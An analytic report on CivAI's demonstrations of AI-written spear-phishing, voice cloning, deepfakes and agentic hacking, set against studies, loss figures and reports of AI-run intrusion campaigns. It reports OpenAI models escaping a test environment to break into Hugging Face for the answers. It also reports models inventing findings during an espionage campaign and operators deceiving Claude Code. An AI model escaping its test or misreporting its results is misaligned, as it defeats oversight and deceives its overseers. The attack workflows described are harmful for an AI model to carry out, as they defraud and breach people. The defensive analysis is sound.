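# CivAI's demonstrations of AI-enabled phishing, scams and cyberattacks

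## What CivAI is, and what its phishing and impersonation demonstrations show

The Civic AI Security Program, or CivAI, is an American nonprofit that gives live software demonstrations of what artificial intelligence can do. Its audiences are mostly lawmakers, public officials and civil society groups, and much of what it shows them is criminal use of AI, including deceptive emails, cloned voices, faked photographs and automated hacking. Two software engineers, Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, founded CivAI in 2023. They had met at Qualia, a real estate software company that Hansen co-founded. Pluribus News reported in *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* in May 2025 that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 prompted them to start CivAI. Hansen had long expected AI to matter a great deal, and ChatGPT persuaded him that it would do so within a couple of years.

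CivAI's founders first aimed their work at state and local governments. In a February press release from Berkeley, California, CivAI (2024) described that focus and announced that it had become a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had set up the consortium to bring companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies together on AI safety. CivAI's audience has since widened. By its own count, it has given more than 100 briefings, to civil society groups on cybercrime, deepfakes and fraud against older people, and to government on subjects that include elections and biological risks. Pluribus News reported that NIST staff, law enforcement officials from the Washington area, a multistate working group of legislators and the American Association of Retired Persons were among those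 who had seen a presentation. Hiregowdara is now chief executive, Elliot Lewis is chief of staff and Andrew Yoon is head of research. Hansen is not on the current leadership list.

In 2025 the founders did not pitch particular policies to lawmakers and described what they offered as a "foundational education". But CivAI is not neutral about AI companies. In its mission statement, CivAI hopes for a world that holds developers responsible for the costs they impose on others, and its *Press* list includes an August 2026 Wall Street Journal opinion piece calling for policies on powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These positions don't make the demonstrations less accurate, but they are a reason to distinguish what the software does from what the presenters say about it.

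Phishing is sending deceptive messages to get someone to reveal information, open a harmful file or send money. Spear-phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or organisation, using facts about them. Both are kinds of social engineering, which is gaining access or money by deceiving people, with or without a technical break-in. Voice cloning is generating speech in a real person's voice from a recording of it. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of a real person.

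Official definitions of phishing vary a little. Those in NIST's *phishing* entry all concern stolen information, and CivAI's own definition is about as narrow. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Social engineering* also covers messages that get people to open harmful attachments or wire money. This wider sense suits CivAI's material better, because scammers who phone with a cloned voice usually want a payment.

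### The private demonstration

Ian Krietzberg, a technology reporter at the financial news site TheStreet, wrote the fullest description of CivAI's private cybercrime demonstration after sitting through it as the target in February 2024. The Hermiston Herald, an Oregon newspaper, also carried his article, under the title *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo* (2024).

The demonstration began with the address of Krietzberg's LinkedIn profile. Hansen chose a subpoena about a colleague as the theme, and 30 seconds later the screen showed a 300-word email in fluent legal language about a fictitious court case. The email named a real colleague, whose name the software had taken from Krietzberg's LinkedIn network.

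The signature included what looked like a link to the sender's LinkedIn profile, but it led to an imitation of the LinkedIn site designed to collect usernames and passwords. Krietzberg noted that the person most likely to click the link is someone trying to check who the sender is. Hansen added that people reuse passwords, so a login captured on one site may open accounts on others.

Hansen chose the pretext, and the software supplied all the details specific to Krietzberg. Generic mass phishing lacks such details, and fraudsters used to have to gather them by hand. Hiregowdara stressed that the software had only read a LinkedIn profile.

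The next part of the demonstration moved from text to pictures. From a single LinkedIn photograph, five years old, the software produced images of Krietzberg in seconds: at the piano, then in an orange jumpsuit behind bars, then holding a gun. He called them somewhat off but passable. After that came the voice. Hansen copied in a 2022 YouTube video in which Krietzberg interviewed a band, and after a minute or so the people on the call were listening to Krietzberg's voice speaking sentences he had never spoken. They thought it remarkably close. (A last part of the demonstration produced imitation news articles, which have more to do with disinformation than with fraud.)

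Pictures like those of a reporter in prison clothes could be used in fraud. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, offered a $25,000 prize for defences against voice cloning, it named two scams. In the family emergency scam, an impostor poses as a distressed relative, using a clone of the relative's voice. A photograph of the relative under arrest would fit that story. In the other, the impostor uses a company executive's cloned voice to call an employee who can transfer money or pay an invoice. Hansen also gives the example of a loved one's cloned voice asking for money in CivAI's *Experts Launch New Deepfake Tool to Educate Public on AI Capabilities* (2024).

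"We haven't trained any models," Hiregowdara told Krietzberg. CivAI combined publicly available text, image and speech generators and added an interface. The founders consider this the main point. The demonstrations did not depend on secret or specialised AI, so anyone else could have obtained the same components in early 2024.

The 2024 demonstration shows less about how much skill a fraudster needs. Hansen argues that AI lowers the amount a criminal needs to know, and to a viewer the process looks as simple as pasting an address and pressing a button. But two professional software engineers built the tool. Viewers can see that it is easy to use, but they have to take on trust how easily a fraudster of ordinary ability could build one. Building one has probably become easier since then, because AI models have become much better at writing software, though the demonstration is not evidence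 either way.

The media in the demonstration are also dated. Krietzberg could find flaws in his images in 2024, but in February 2026 CivAI told a television station that within a year it might be impossible to judge from a video's content alone whether AI had made it.

### The public version

Anyone can try a version of the email demonstration, CivAI's *The Future of Phishing*, online. The visitor names a public figure or a fictional character, and the demonstration then runs in three parts.

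In the first part, the software collects information about the target and proposes several strategies for a personalised attack. In the demonstration Krietzberg saw, Hansen had picked the pretext by hand, but here the software suggests it. In the second part, the software follows one of the strategies to write an email under an invented name. Both the approach and the wording change with the target. A famous athlete may get an offer from a brand that matters in their region, a professor an invitation to a small conference in their field, and a business owner a proposed partnership. The signature again includes a LinkedIn link, and the email is meant to make the target curious about the sender so that they click it. In the third part, the link leads to a copy of LinkedIn's sign-in page that would send whatever the target typed to the attacker. The page's web address has one extra letter, which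 a careful visitor can notice.

CivAI uses these three parts to argue that personal attention used to be worth a criminal's time only for important targets, and that criminals can now "treat everyone like a VIP". The demonstration is a slightly odd fit for this claim, because visitors can try it only on VIPs, real or imaginary. A celebrity's interests, projects and associates are widely documented online, and many of them will have appeared in a text model's training data. There is much less online about a school secretary in a small town. The private demonstration is better evidence for the claim about everyone, since Krietzberg was a working reporter and the software started from his LinkedIn profile. But even he has more information about himself online than most people do, including the interview that supplied his voice.

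The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US nonprofit that teaches the public about online safety, also offers the tool. It published *AI and the Future of Phishing* in March 2026, ahead of the April campaign described in its *AI Fools* (2026). Visitors choose a public figure, watch the software profile that person's vulnerabilities, and then read the phishing email, reply to it or click its link. The Alliance tells visitors that everything after the reply or click is simulated, and warns them never to enter a real password in this or any other simulation.

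The National Cybersecurity Alliance also uses CivAI's work on impersonation. Its *Human vs AI* urges families and colleagues to agree on a safe word, a private phrase that a caller must give to prove who they are. One exercise plays three recorded conversations, only one of which has human voices on both sides, and asks the visitor to tell them apart. Another, which CivAI supplied, uses the visitor's photograph to show them in a faked emergency, such as an arrest, that a scammer might send to relatives.

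A third demonstration, also from CivAI, is a spoken conversation with an AI character that may cry or shout. It began in 2025 as a voice game, and in CivAI's original description the visitor tries to persuade the character. The character is not someone the visitor knows, so this is not a demonstration of voice cloning, though it is easily mistaken for one. It shows that software can hold an emotional conversation in real time. A criminal would need that ability as well as a cloned voice to keep up a long telephone call.

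### Why some demonstrations are private

CivAI keeps its stronger cybercrime demonstrations off the open web. Its *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats* says this is "to prevent any possibility of misuse". Organisations that want to see them must apply for approval. CivAI has given private showings to policymakers, companies and journalists.

The public demonstrations limit who can be targeted. The phishing tool accepts only famous or fictional people. CivAI's *Introducing the Deepfake Sandbox* presents a tool, open to all since July 2024, that makes a fake image in about five seconds. The target is the visitor, who starts by taking a selfie. Under CivAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024), the server deletes both the selfie and the result immediately unless the visitor chooses to share the image. CivAI can ask permission before it impersonates a named private individual or an official. Josh Lowenthal,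 a California assemblymember, agreed to let the founders clone his voice and image for a presentation to legislative staff in Sacramento in May 2025, according to Pluribus News.

If every component is public, the rule seems unlikely to stop skilled criminals, who can assemble the tool themselves. But CivAI does withhold a single screen that turns a stranger's profile into a tailored email with no engineering, and by its own account of the threat, this convenience is what has changed. A free website that did this for any name would be a spear-phishing service. The limit to public figures reduces this danger but doesn't entirely remove it, because criminals can phish public figures too.

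### What is real and what is staged

CivAI calls its demonstrations "incontrovertible" because people can interact with them firsthand. Whether that is fair depends on the stage of the attack. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security divides a social engineering attack into the bait (researching the target and preparing a story), the hook (drawing the target in), the attack itself (the target gives up information or does something harmful), the escape and the aftermath.

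In both versions of the phishing demonstration, software gathers facts about an actual person, whom a sceptic can choose, and uses them to write a new email on the spot. CivAI also generates the cloned voice and the faked photographs on the spot, from material the audience has watched it put in. To this extent, calling the demonstrations "incontrovertible" is hardly an exaggeration.

The demonstrations show less clearly whether the messages would deceive people. The text is genuine phishing text, but its readers know it is part of a demonstration. Krietzberg knew the message was fake before he read it, and his account includes no spam filter or crowded inbox. The people who found his cloned voice so close knew it was a clone, and visitors to the public site play the part of a celebrity. Only experiments on unsuspecting recipients can measure how many would click the link.

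Everything after that point is staged. The imitation login page is an illustration, and in the public version the victim's reply is simulated. No one loses a password or wires bail money. The demonstrations also leave out the aftermath, including what criminals call the cash-out, which means turning stolen credentials, data or access into money. Hansen's remark about reused passwords is a reasonable account of how that might happen, but the software does not show it.

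Each demonstration therefore shows that something can be done, but not how often it works or how often it happens. One case is enough to show that AI can write a spear-phishing email from a LinkedIn profile, since the email is there to read. None of the demonstrations shows an actual theft, and ordinary defences can block one. The Canadian Centre recommends phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password and that an imitation site cannot simply relay. The password typed into CivAI's fake LinkedIn page would not be enough to get into an account with that protection.

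## Has AI made targeted phishing cheap and scalable?

CivAI's demonstrations show that software can write a tailored phishing email. In its articles, CivAI goes further and argues that this changes whom criminals attack and how much they steal. The argument runs across three pieces: the text around the public phishing demonstration and two articles from January 2026, CivAI's *Before the AI Cybercrime Wave*, written with the nonprofit Global Cyber Alliance, and CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime*. Put together, it has four premises:

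1. AI can personalise a message for almost nothing.
2. Messages written this way work about as well as an expert's.
3. Ordinary people and small organisations therefore become worth a personal attack.
4. Attacks and losses will grow.

The evidence is strongest for the claim about cost and weakest for the claim about growth.

### The click-through experiment

CivAI relies on a single experiment for evidence of both the cost and the effectiveness of AI phishing. It first appeared in a 2024 preprint by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, and then in fuller form in a 2026 journal article, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*.

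The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers around university campuses and emails to university groups, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work. They expected targeted marketing emails, because the researchers did not mention phishing or say that they would record who clicked a link. The researchers then randomly assigned each volunteer to one of four groups.

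| Group | Email | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A reworked spam message about a research workshop | 12% |
| Human experts | One invitation to join a research project, written for the whole group | 54% |
| Fully automated AI | A separate email for each person, using facts the software found online | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, with a person checking and sometimes editing | 56% |

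The AI emails drew clicks at about the same rate as the experts' email, so an attacker who already has a good human writer would gain few or no extra clicks by switching to AI. The advantage has to come from lower cost. CivAI's statement that AI emails got "more than 4x the clickthrough rate" compares them with the control group's spam, and the human experts' email had the same lead over that spam.

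Each group had about 25 people, of whom 3 clicked in the control group and 13 or 14 in each of the others. That is enough to show that the expert and AI emails both did better than spam, but not that they were equally good, since a 54% click rate in a group this size has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 71%. A formatting error may also have helped the experts. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link spread over a large block of text, and 8 of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the email as intended. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance.

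The expert email was also a single text aimed at researchers in general, so nobody tested the AI against an expert who had spent half an hour studying each target. If one well-written email did as well as two dozen individually researched ones, it isn't obvious how much the personalisation contributed. Some evidence suggests it mattered. About 40% of the responses from the AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% from the expert group and none from the control group. Heiding and colleagues expect the single email to do badly with a more mixed audience, because it appealed to something all these recipients had in common.

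I would be wrong to read 54% as the rate in an ordinary inbox.

The volunteers were expecting emails relevant to their work. The researchers also dropped control messages that spam filters had blocked in pilot tests, so the rates are for messages that reach the reader. However, the main models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and current models probably write at least as well.

### What an email costs

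The evidence on cost is better, and it supports CivAI's claim that criminals can automate most personalisation "for pennies". The software typically consulted two to five online sources about each target, then wrote a profile and an email, for about four cents per target in model fees. Heiding and colleagues judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful, while 4% described the wrong person. Two of the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, which took them about 34 minutes per target.

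The study's most quoted number, "50 times", is an increase in profit of up to 50 times for large campaigns in both versions of the paper. CivAI reports it correctly, but some summaries present it as a fifty-fold cut in costs. CivAI's other figure, a 90% cut in costs, is close to the study's 92%, which is the human time saved when a person still checks each AI email.

The profit figure comes from a model. Expected profit per email is

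p × q × m − w × t − C

where p is the click-through rate, q the share of clicks that end in money for the criminal, m the amount stolen, w the hourly wage the criminal could earn elsewhere, t the time spent and C the fixed cost of sending. Only some of these come from the experiment. The researchers took m, $136, from industry estimates. They found no credible figures for q in phishing, so they borrowed the rates at which legitimate marketing turns clicks into the desired action: 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%. With the middle value and American wages, the expert loses about $31 an hour compared with ordinary work, and the fully automated system makes about $66.

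That gap depends heavily on t, which the model sets at 30 minutes per email for the expert. But the experts in the experiment wrote one email for 24 people. If the half hour is divided among all 24 recipients, the same formula gives the expert a profit of about $48 an hour instead of a loss. So the model supports a large advantage for AI when each target needs a separate email, but a much smaller one when a single well-written email works for a whole group.

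Heiding and colleagues estimate that they spent 260 hours developing their software, worth about $16,000. At low foreign wages, an attacker would recover this cost after about 2,800 targets if q is high, 9,900 if it is in the middle and 46,000 if it is low. Those numbers are small for an organised fraud group, but not for a lone beginner.

### The test on older volunteers

A second experiment used ordinary chatbots without any custom software. Reuters reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails for a September 2025 investigation, *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work. Working with Heiding, they tested these on 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11% clicked.

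Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, report that the emails fooled 12 of the 108 volunteers. Reuters compares this 11% with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients fooled staff with 5.8% of their simulated phishing emails. But Reuters' figure is a share of people, while Proofpoint's is a share of emails. Each volunteer received one to three emails, 268 in total, so 4.5% of the chatbots' emails succeeded, slightly lower than Proofpoint's figure. Even this comparison is rough, because Proofpoint's clients tested employees and the study tested retired volunteers.

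The test shows that a widely available chatbot can write an email that some older people will click, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI does this as well as an expert. Heiding and Lermen think the true click rate could be higher, since the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and may have been more careful than usual. However, the reporters chose the most promising emails, which would tend to raise the measured rate.

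### Who becomes worth attacking

An invented example helps to test CivAI's claim that cheap personalisation makes ordinary people worth attacking.

Suppose a message costs c to write and send and succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, the criminal takes V from the victim and spends k on cashing out. The attack is profitable on average if p × (V − k) > c, or equivalently, if V > c/p + k.

Suppose p, the chance that a message succeeds, is 1%, and k, the cost of cashing out each success, is $100. If a handmade message costs $20, the criminal spends $2,000 on messages per success, so a victim must yield more than $2,100 for the attack to be profitable. If AI cuts the cost of a message to 5 cents, the criminal spends $5 on messages per success and the threshold drops to $105. Far more people are worth attacking at that threshold, so CivAI's reasoning works up to this point. But cash-out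 makes up $100 of the new threshold, so halving its cost would lower the threshold by $50, while making messages free would lower it by only $5.

Mass phishing was also profitable against ordinary people before AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a generic message costs a tenth of a cent and fools one person in 10,000. Phishing is then profitable against anyone worth more than $110, almost the same threshold as with AI. But against victims worth $500, the generic message earns about 4 cents on average and the AI message about $3.95. A criminal with a limited list of targets would much prefer the AI message.

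CivAI recognises the cash-out problem. It says criminals have not heavily exploited most stolen data because "it's hard to profit from it", and expects AI to help them by picking out the most sensitive material and tailoring extortion threats to each victim. If that happens, k falls too and the argument becomes much stronger. Anthropic's reports of AI-run intrusions are relevant here, but the phishing experiments aren't. Heiding and colleagues omit the time needed to turn a click into money from their model, which they say probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

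Two cases in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) show how criminals can fail to collect the money after the deception has worked, when a better-written email would not have helped them. In March 2025, an email falsely claiming to be from a title company directed an older home buyer in Missouri to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had the account frozen. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and its bank was able to recall the money because of the earlier freeze.

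CivAI suggests that attacking hundreds of small organisations could become more profitable than concentrating on well-defended large companies. This is plausible, since a small charity or medical practice may have more money than a private individual and no security staff. As evidence, CivAI cites a survey in which 60% of small businesses called cyberattacks their biggest threat, but the survey measures how worried businesses are, which could be the same whether or not AI had changed anything.

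### Criminal use and losses so far

Criminals use AI to write. Three former forced labourers told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT in Southeast Asian scam compounds to translate, role-play and write replies to victims. The extent of this use is harder to measure, because one cannot tell from a finished email whether AI wrote it.

The best measurement comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who worked with the security company Barracuda to study malicious and unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that they assumed people had written nearly every email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They could therefore estimate their detector's false-alarm rate from how often it labelled those older emails as AI-written.

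Researchers estimated that by April 2025, AI had written at least 51% of spam but only about 14% of business email compromise attacks. In these attacks, a criminal poses as an executive, supplier or other trusted contact to get a payment or information, which is much closer than spam to the targeted phishing that CivAI demonstrates. The researchers also found signs that attackers used AI to polish their wording and produce many versions of the same message, which takes far less work than researching each victim. The estimate is more than a year old, however, and covers only emails that Barracuda detected.

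CivAI cites several more dramatic figures, and they measure different things:

- CivAI credits a report by KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, with the finding that AI drafted 82.6% of phishing emails detected between September 2024 and February 2025. Even if this is right, it concerns who wrote the emails and leaves open whether they were personal or successful. It is also far above the 14% for business email compromise, though the two figures cover different kinds of email.
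- The claim that 91% of cyberattacks start with email is about how attacks begin. It would be just as true if people had written every email.
- CivAI credits "a CFO survey" for the statement that 85% of cybersecurity professionals blame generative AI for the recent increase in attacks. This is a measure of professional opinion.

Complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center are the fullest public record of losses. Reported losses from all internet crime reached $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26% from 2024. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints with AI-related information, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses. The FBI also counted 803 phishing complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $10 million. AI-related business email compromise cost $30 million, or 1% of all losses from that crime.

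These AI figures are probably too low, perhaps by a lot. They depend on victims noticing AI, and the FBI itself warns that many do not realise how far it may be involved. There is no earlier count to compare them with either. The totals for each crime avoid the problem of recognising AI, but they don't all point the same way:

| Reported to the FBI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
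| Phishing and spoofing losses | $19 million | $70 million | $216 million |
| Business email compromise complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Business email compromise losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |

Phishing losses grew more than elevenfold in two years while complaints fell by a third. Fewer but more effective attacks could explain this pattern, as one might expect from CivAI's argument, but so could changes in reporting. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064 over the same period. Such a large rise during an overall fall seems to reflect, at least partly, a change in who reports or how the FBI records complaints. The FBI also files many frauds that begin with a deceptive message under categories other than phishing.

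Losses from business email compromise are a better indicator of the effects of cheap, tailored email, and they rose only about 3% in two years. If AI had already transformed targeted phishing, they would probably have risen more. The growth CivAI predicts may still come, but these figures are only weak evidence that it has begun.

### AI as a phishing filter

Future losses also depend on how well AI can catch phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each of 363 phishing emails was. It flagged 97% of them, including every AI-written one, and raised no false alarms on legitimate email. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails that the researchers had sent to their volunteers.

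The absence of false alarms is weak evidence because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of real messages, too many for any office to accept, would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. The detection rate is more encouraging because Claude often flagged the sender's address or details about the sender, which better writing would not fix.

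Screening is also cheap. The researchers estimated that it costs $3 to $9 per thousand emails with more recent models. On their most cautious assumption about how many clicks lead to a loss, screening every email pays for itself once phishing makes up 0.7% to 2.6% of email, depending on the model. They put the actual share at roughly 1%, so on that assumption it pays for itself with some models but not others. The case for it is strong if clicks lead to losses more often.

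Heiding and Lermen are less hopeful about filters that judge an email by its text. Fraudulent and honest messages can have identical wording, and attackers can test their drafts on the same models that defenders use. Heiding and Lermen prefer cryptographic proof of who sent a message, which does not depend on spotting suspicious language. CivAI accepts that AI can help defenders but doubts that small businesses, especially those without technical staff, will adopt the new tools quickly.

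## The hacking demonstration and the claim that intrusions can be automated

CivAI's early cybercrime demonstrations all depend on fooling a person. By January 2026, CivAI was also warning about attacks on software itself. Its article with the Global Cyber Alliance covers phishing, then AI that finds and exploits vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an outsider do things the owner never intended. Teaching staff to spot suspicious emails does little against such an attack, because nobody has to click on anything.

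CivAI's *AI in Local Government*, written with the National League of Cities in March 2026, opens with an example of the damage ransomware can do to a city. In a ransomware attack, criminals typically lock up an organisation's data and demand payment. In early 2025 the ransomware group Qilin shut down Cleveland Municipal Court for a week. The court needed more than three weeks to resume normal work and rescheduled dozens of trials. CivAI mentions reports that Qilin and similar groups are building AI into their operations, but it doesn't say that AI played any part in the Cleveland attack.

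### The hospital website

On 29 July 2026, Hiregowdara briefed representatives of 21 cities online. The Strong Cities Network, the network of local governments that hosted the briefing, summarised it in *Understanding AI-Driven Threats to Local Governments and Social Cohesion*. He opened with an incident from earlier that month, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Nobody had asked the models to do this, so it was not criminal misuse.

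In the live demonstration that followed, the audience saw a realistic website for a fictional hospital, and Hiregowdara told an AI agent to attack it. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The agent explored the site and started several copies of itself, which worked in parallel and coordinated in plain English. It quickly found a vulnerability that led to hidden staff pages, a patient portal and the contents of a database, including patient records and payment details.

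The hacking demonstration goes one step further than the phishing demonstration, where everything after the click is staged. The software does break in, although the hospital is fictional. Hiregowdara said that ransomware was the most likely aim of an attack on a city, but the demonstration ended with the records on the screen and didn't show an attacker making money from them.

He also told the officials that the site was less secure than most municipal systems, but that they should not assume the difference was enough to protect them.

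CivAI's larger claim is that municipalities, charities and small businesses will increasingly face attacks as sophisticated as those now aimed at the largest companies. Drawing that conclusion from the hospital website demonstration requires assuming that many small organisations are about as weakly defended as the test site, that criminals can obtain such an agent and make it work, and that they can turn what they steal into money. If all three assumptions are true, cheaper attacks make smaller victims worth attacking, as in the break-even example for phishing.

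The demonstration supports only the first step of the argument, that an agent can break into a weak site with very little human direction. Strong Cities Network's summary doesn't include the number of failed attempts or mention anyone monitoring the site and trying to keep the intruder out.

Hiregowdara acknowledges that the demonstration site was weaker than most cities' systems, so breaking into it doesn't show that an agent could break into a typical city's systems, and the demonstration doesn't support his claim about the gap. Stronger models' results against well-tested software support the claim better. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser during controlled tests. One flaw, in an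 operating system designed for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The software that runs city websites has probably had less scrutiny. But breaking into a working organisation takes more than one flaw, and the evidence on that comes from real attacks.

### The campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

CivAI's main evidence, cited in both its January and March articles, is a spying campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 Anthropic caught what it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

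The human operators chose the targets and lied to the model about the work's purpose. AI agents then mapped the targets' systems, looked for vulnerabilities, exploited them, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of this tactical work. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take. In one sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

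That percentage measures how much of the work was automated, not how many intrusions succeeded. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions among 30 targets. If that means four or five, the group breached about one target in seven. CivAI reports the automation figure correctly but leaves out how many intrusions succeeded. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* mistakes the number of targets for the number of breaches, opening with the claim that the group breached at least 30 organisations. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

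The March article introduces the campaign as an example of what AI lets criminals do. But these attackers were apparently spies, who don't need to make money from what they steal, so the case can't show that attacking small victims is profitable.

Security researchers disputed how new and how autonomous the campaign was. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack. He also said defenders could already detect the techniques Anthropic described. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared such indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often humans had to intervene. CivAI's January article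 opens with a warning about automated attacks that Easterly made in response to the same report, but it leaves out her doubts.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that academics were divided too. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure and thought that existing scripts could achieve similar savings. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but found it alarming that the AI had largely directed them. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* adds that some researchers suspected the claims were marketing. The suspicion is understandable, since Anthropic sells AI to defenders and argued in the same report that they need it.

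For CivAI's argument, the amount of skilled labour an attack requires matters more than the exact percentage. Klein said the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. He also said that the hardest part was building the framework that directed the agents, which people did. As with the phishing software, this work is the same however many attacks follow, and it is the greatest burden for a lone beginner.

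### What attackers did with AI in 2026

By September 2026, much of that fixed cost was gone. Anyone can now download frameworks that do much of what the spies' framework did, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's investigators found the same way of working in every class of attacker they looked at, from state services to lone individuals.

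The closest match to CivAI's warning involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours it also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations, and AI agents did nearly all the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a Chinese-speaking operation, run partly by undergraduates, that found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Zero-days are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed.

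Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical misuse. Humans still picked the targets and reviewed what the agents took. But the attackers in the hacking cases did all this without Anthropic's strongest models.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses a broader sample. It compares a year of attacks with a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, based on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) lists as a main finding that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. This sample is also selective, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic had caught and knew a good deal about.

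Google has evidence independent of what Anthropic sees among its own customers. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026) told a House subcommittee in June that Google's threat intelligence group, which she heads, had confirmed only one case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a working method of attacking a previously unknown flaw. Criminals planned to use it on a mass scale, but Google and the software's maker fixed the flaw first. Joyce expects that other such exploits are already in use. She also described a suspected Chinese group using agents to probe Asian technology firms, and said that attackers don't need the newest models if they build good software around an older one.

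AI has shown much more hacking ability in tests than in that single confirmed case. At the same hearing, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies support, said that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex practice range built by the UK AI Security Institute. Criminals may simply have been slow to use these abilities.

Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* lists restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change tactics as reasons for the delay. Some of these reasons were weakening by July. Downloadable models were approaching the hacking ability of the leading closed ones, and underground markets sold models with their safeguards removed. But one analyst said hackers still preferred Claude and ChatGPT because open models take expertise and computing power to run.

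Axios also describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which one hacker used AI agents to write attack code, steal data and negotiate with the victim, according to the security company Sysdig. When some code failed, the agent rewrote it in 31 seconds. A Sysdig specialist thought that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. But an analyst at another company noted that the AI may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, so a payment might not have reached the hacker. The analyst also noted that the attack had not encrypted the data in a way that allowed recovery.

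This evidence makes it hard to keep arguing that automated intrusion is only a laboratory result. It is weaker evidence that attackers are turning to small organisations. The victims in Anthropic's September report include ministries, an airline, an energy company and a large technology provider, along with a nonprofit and a French retail chain. In October, The Information's *How Bank Hackers Got Claude to Do Their Dirty Work* added banks to the list. None of these sources counts attacks by size of victim, so they can't show whether small organisations make up a growing share.

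The ShinyHunters case also suggests that small organisations may become victims even when they aren't worth attacking individually. A criminal who breaks into one software supplier gets data on hundreds of its customers, large and small. A school district could lose its records this way even if its own website were secure. The hospital demonstration doesn't show this kind of attack.

### Finding flaws and using them

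On 7 October 2026, CivAI commented to Bank Info Security on why attackers may not immediately exploit the flaws that AI finds. The data so far are consistent with that view. The security company VulnCheck examined 1,061 published flaws found with AI's help and could confirm that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. That is about the same rate as for all flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

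A flaw is of little use to a criminal who can't reach the affected system or make money once inside. However, the 1.3% covers only flaws whose discovery was publicly credited to AI. Criminals who find flaws with AI have good reason to keep quiet, so the figure is a poor guide to what they are finding.

Attackers are also getting faster. The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* reports from the same data that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80 in the first half of 2026. It also reports that attackers had used about 23% of the exploited flaws by the day of publication. A town that installs updates every three months would often install them too late.

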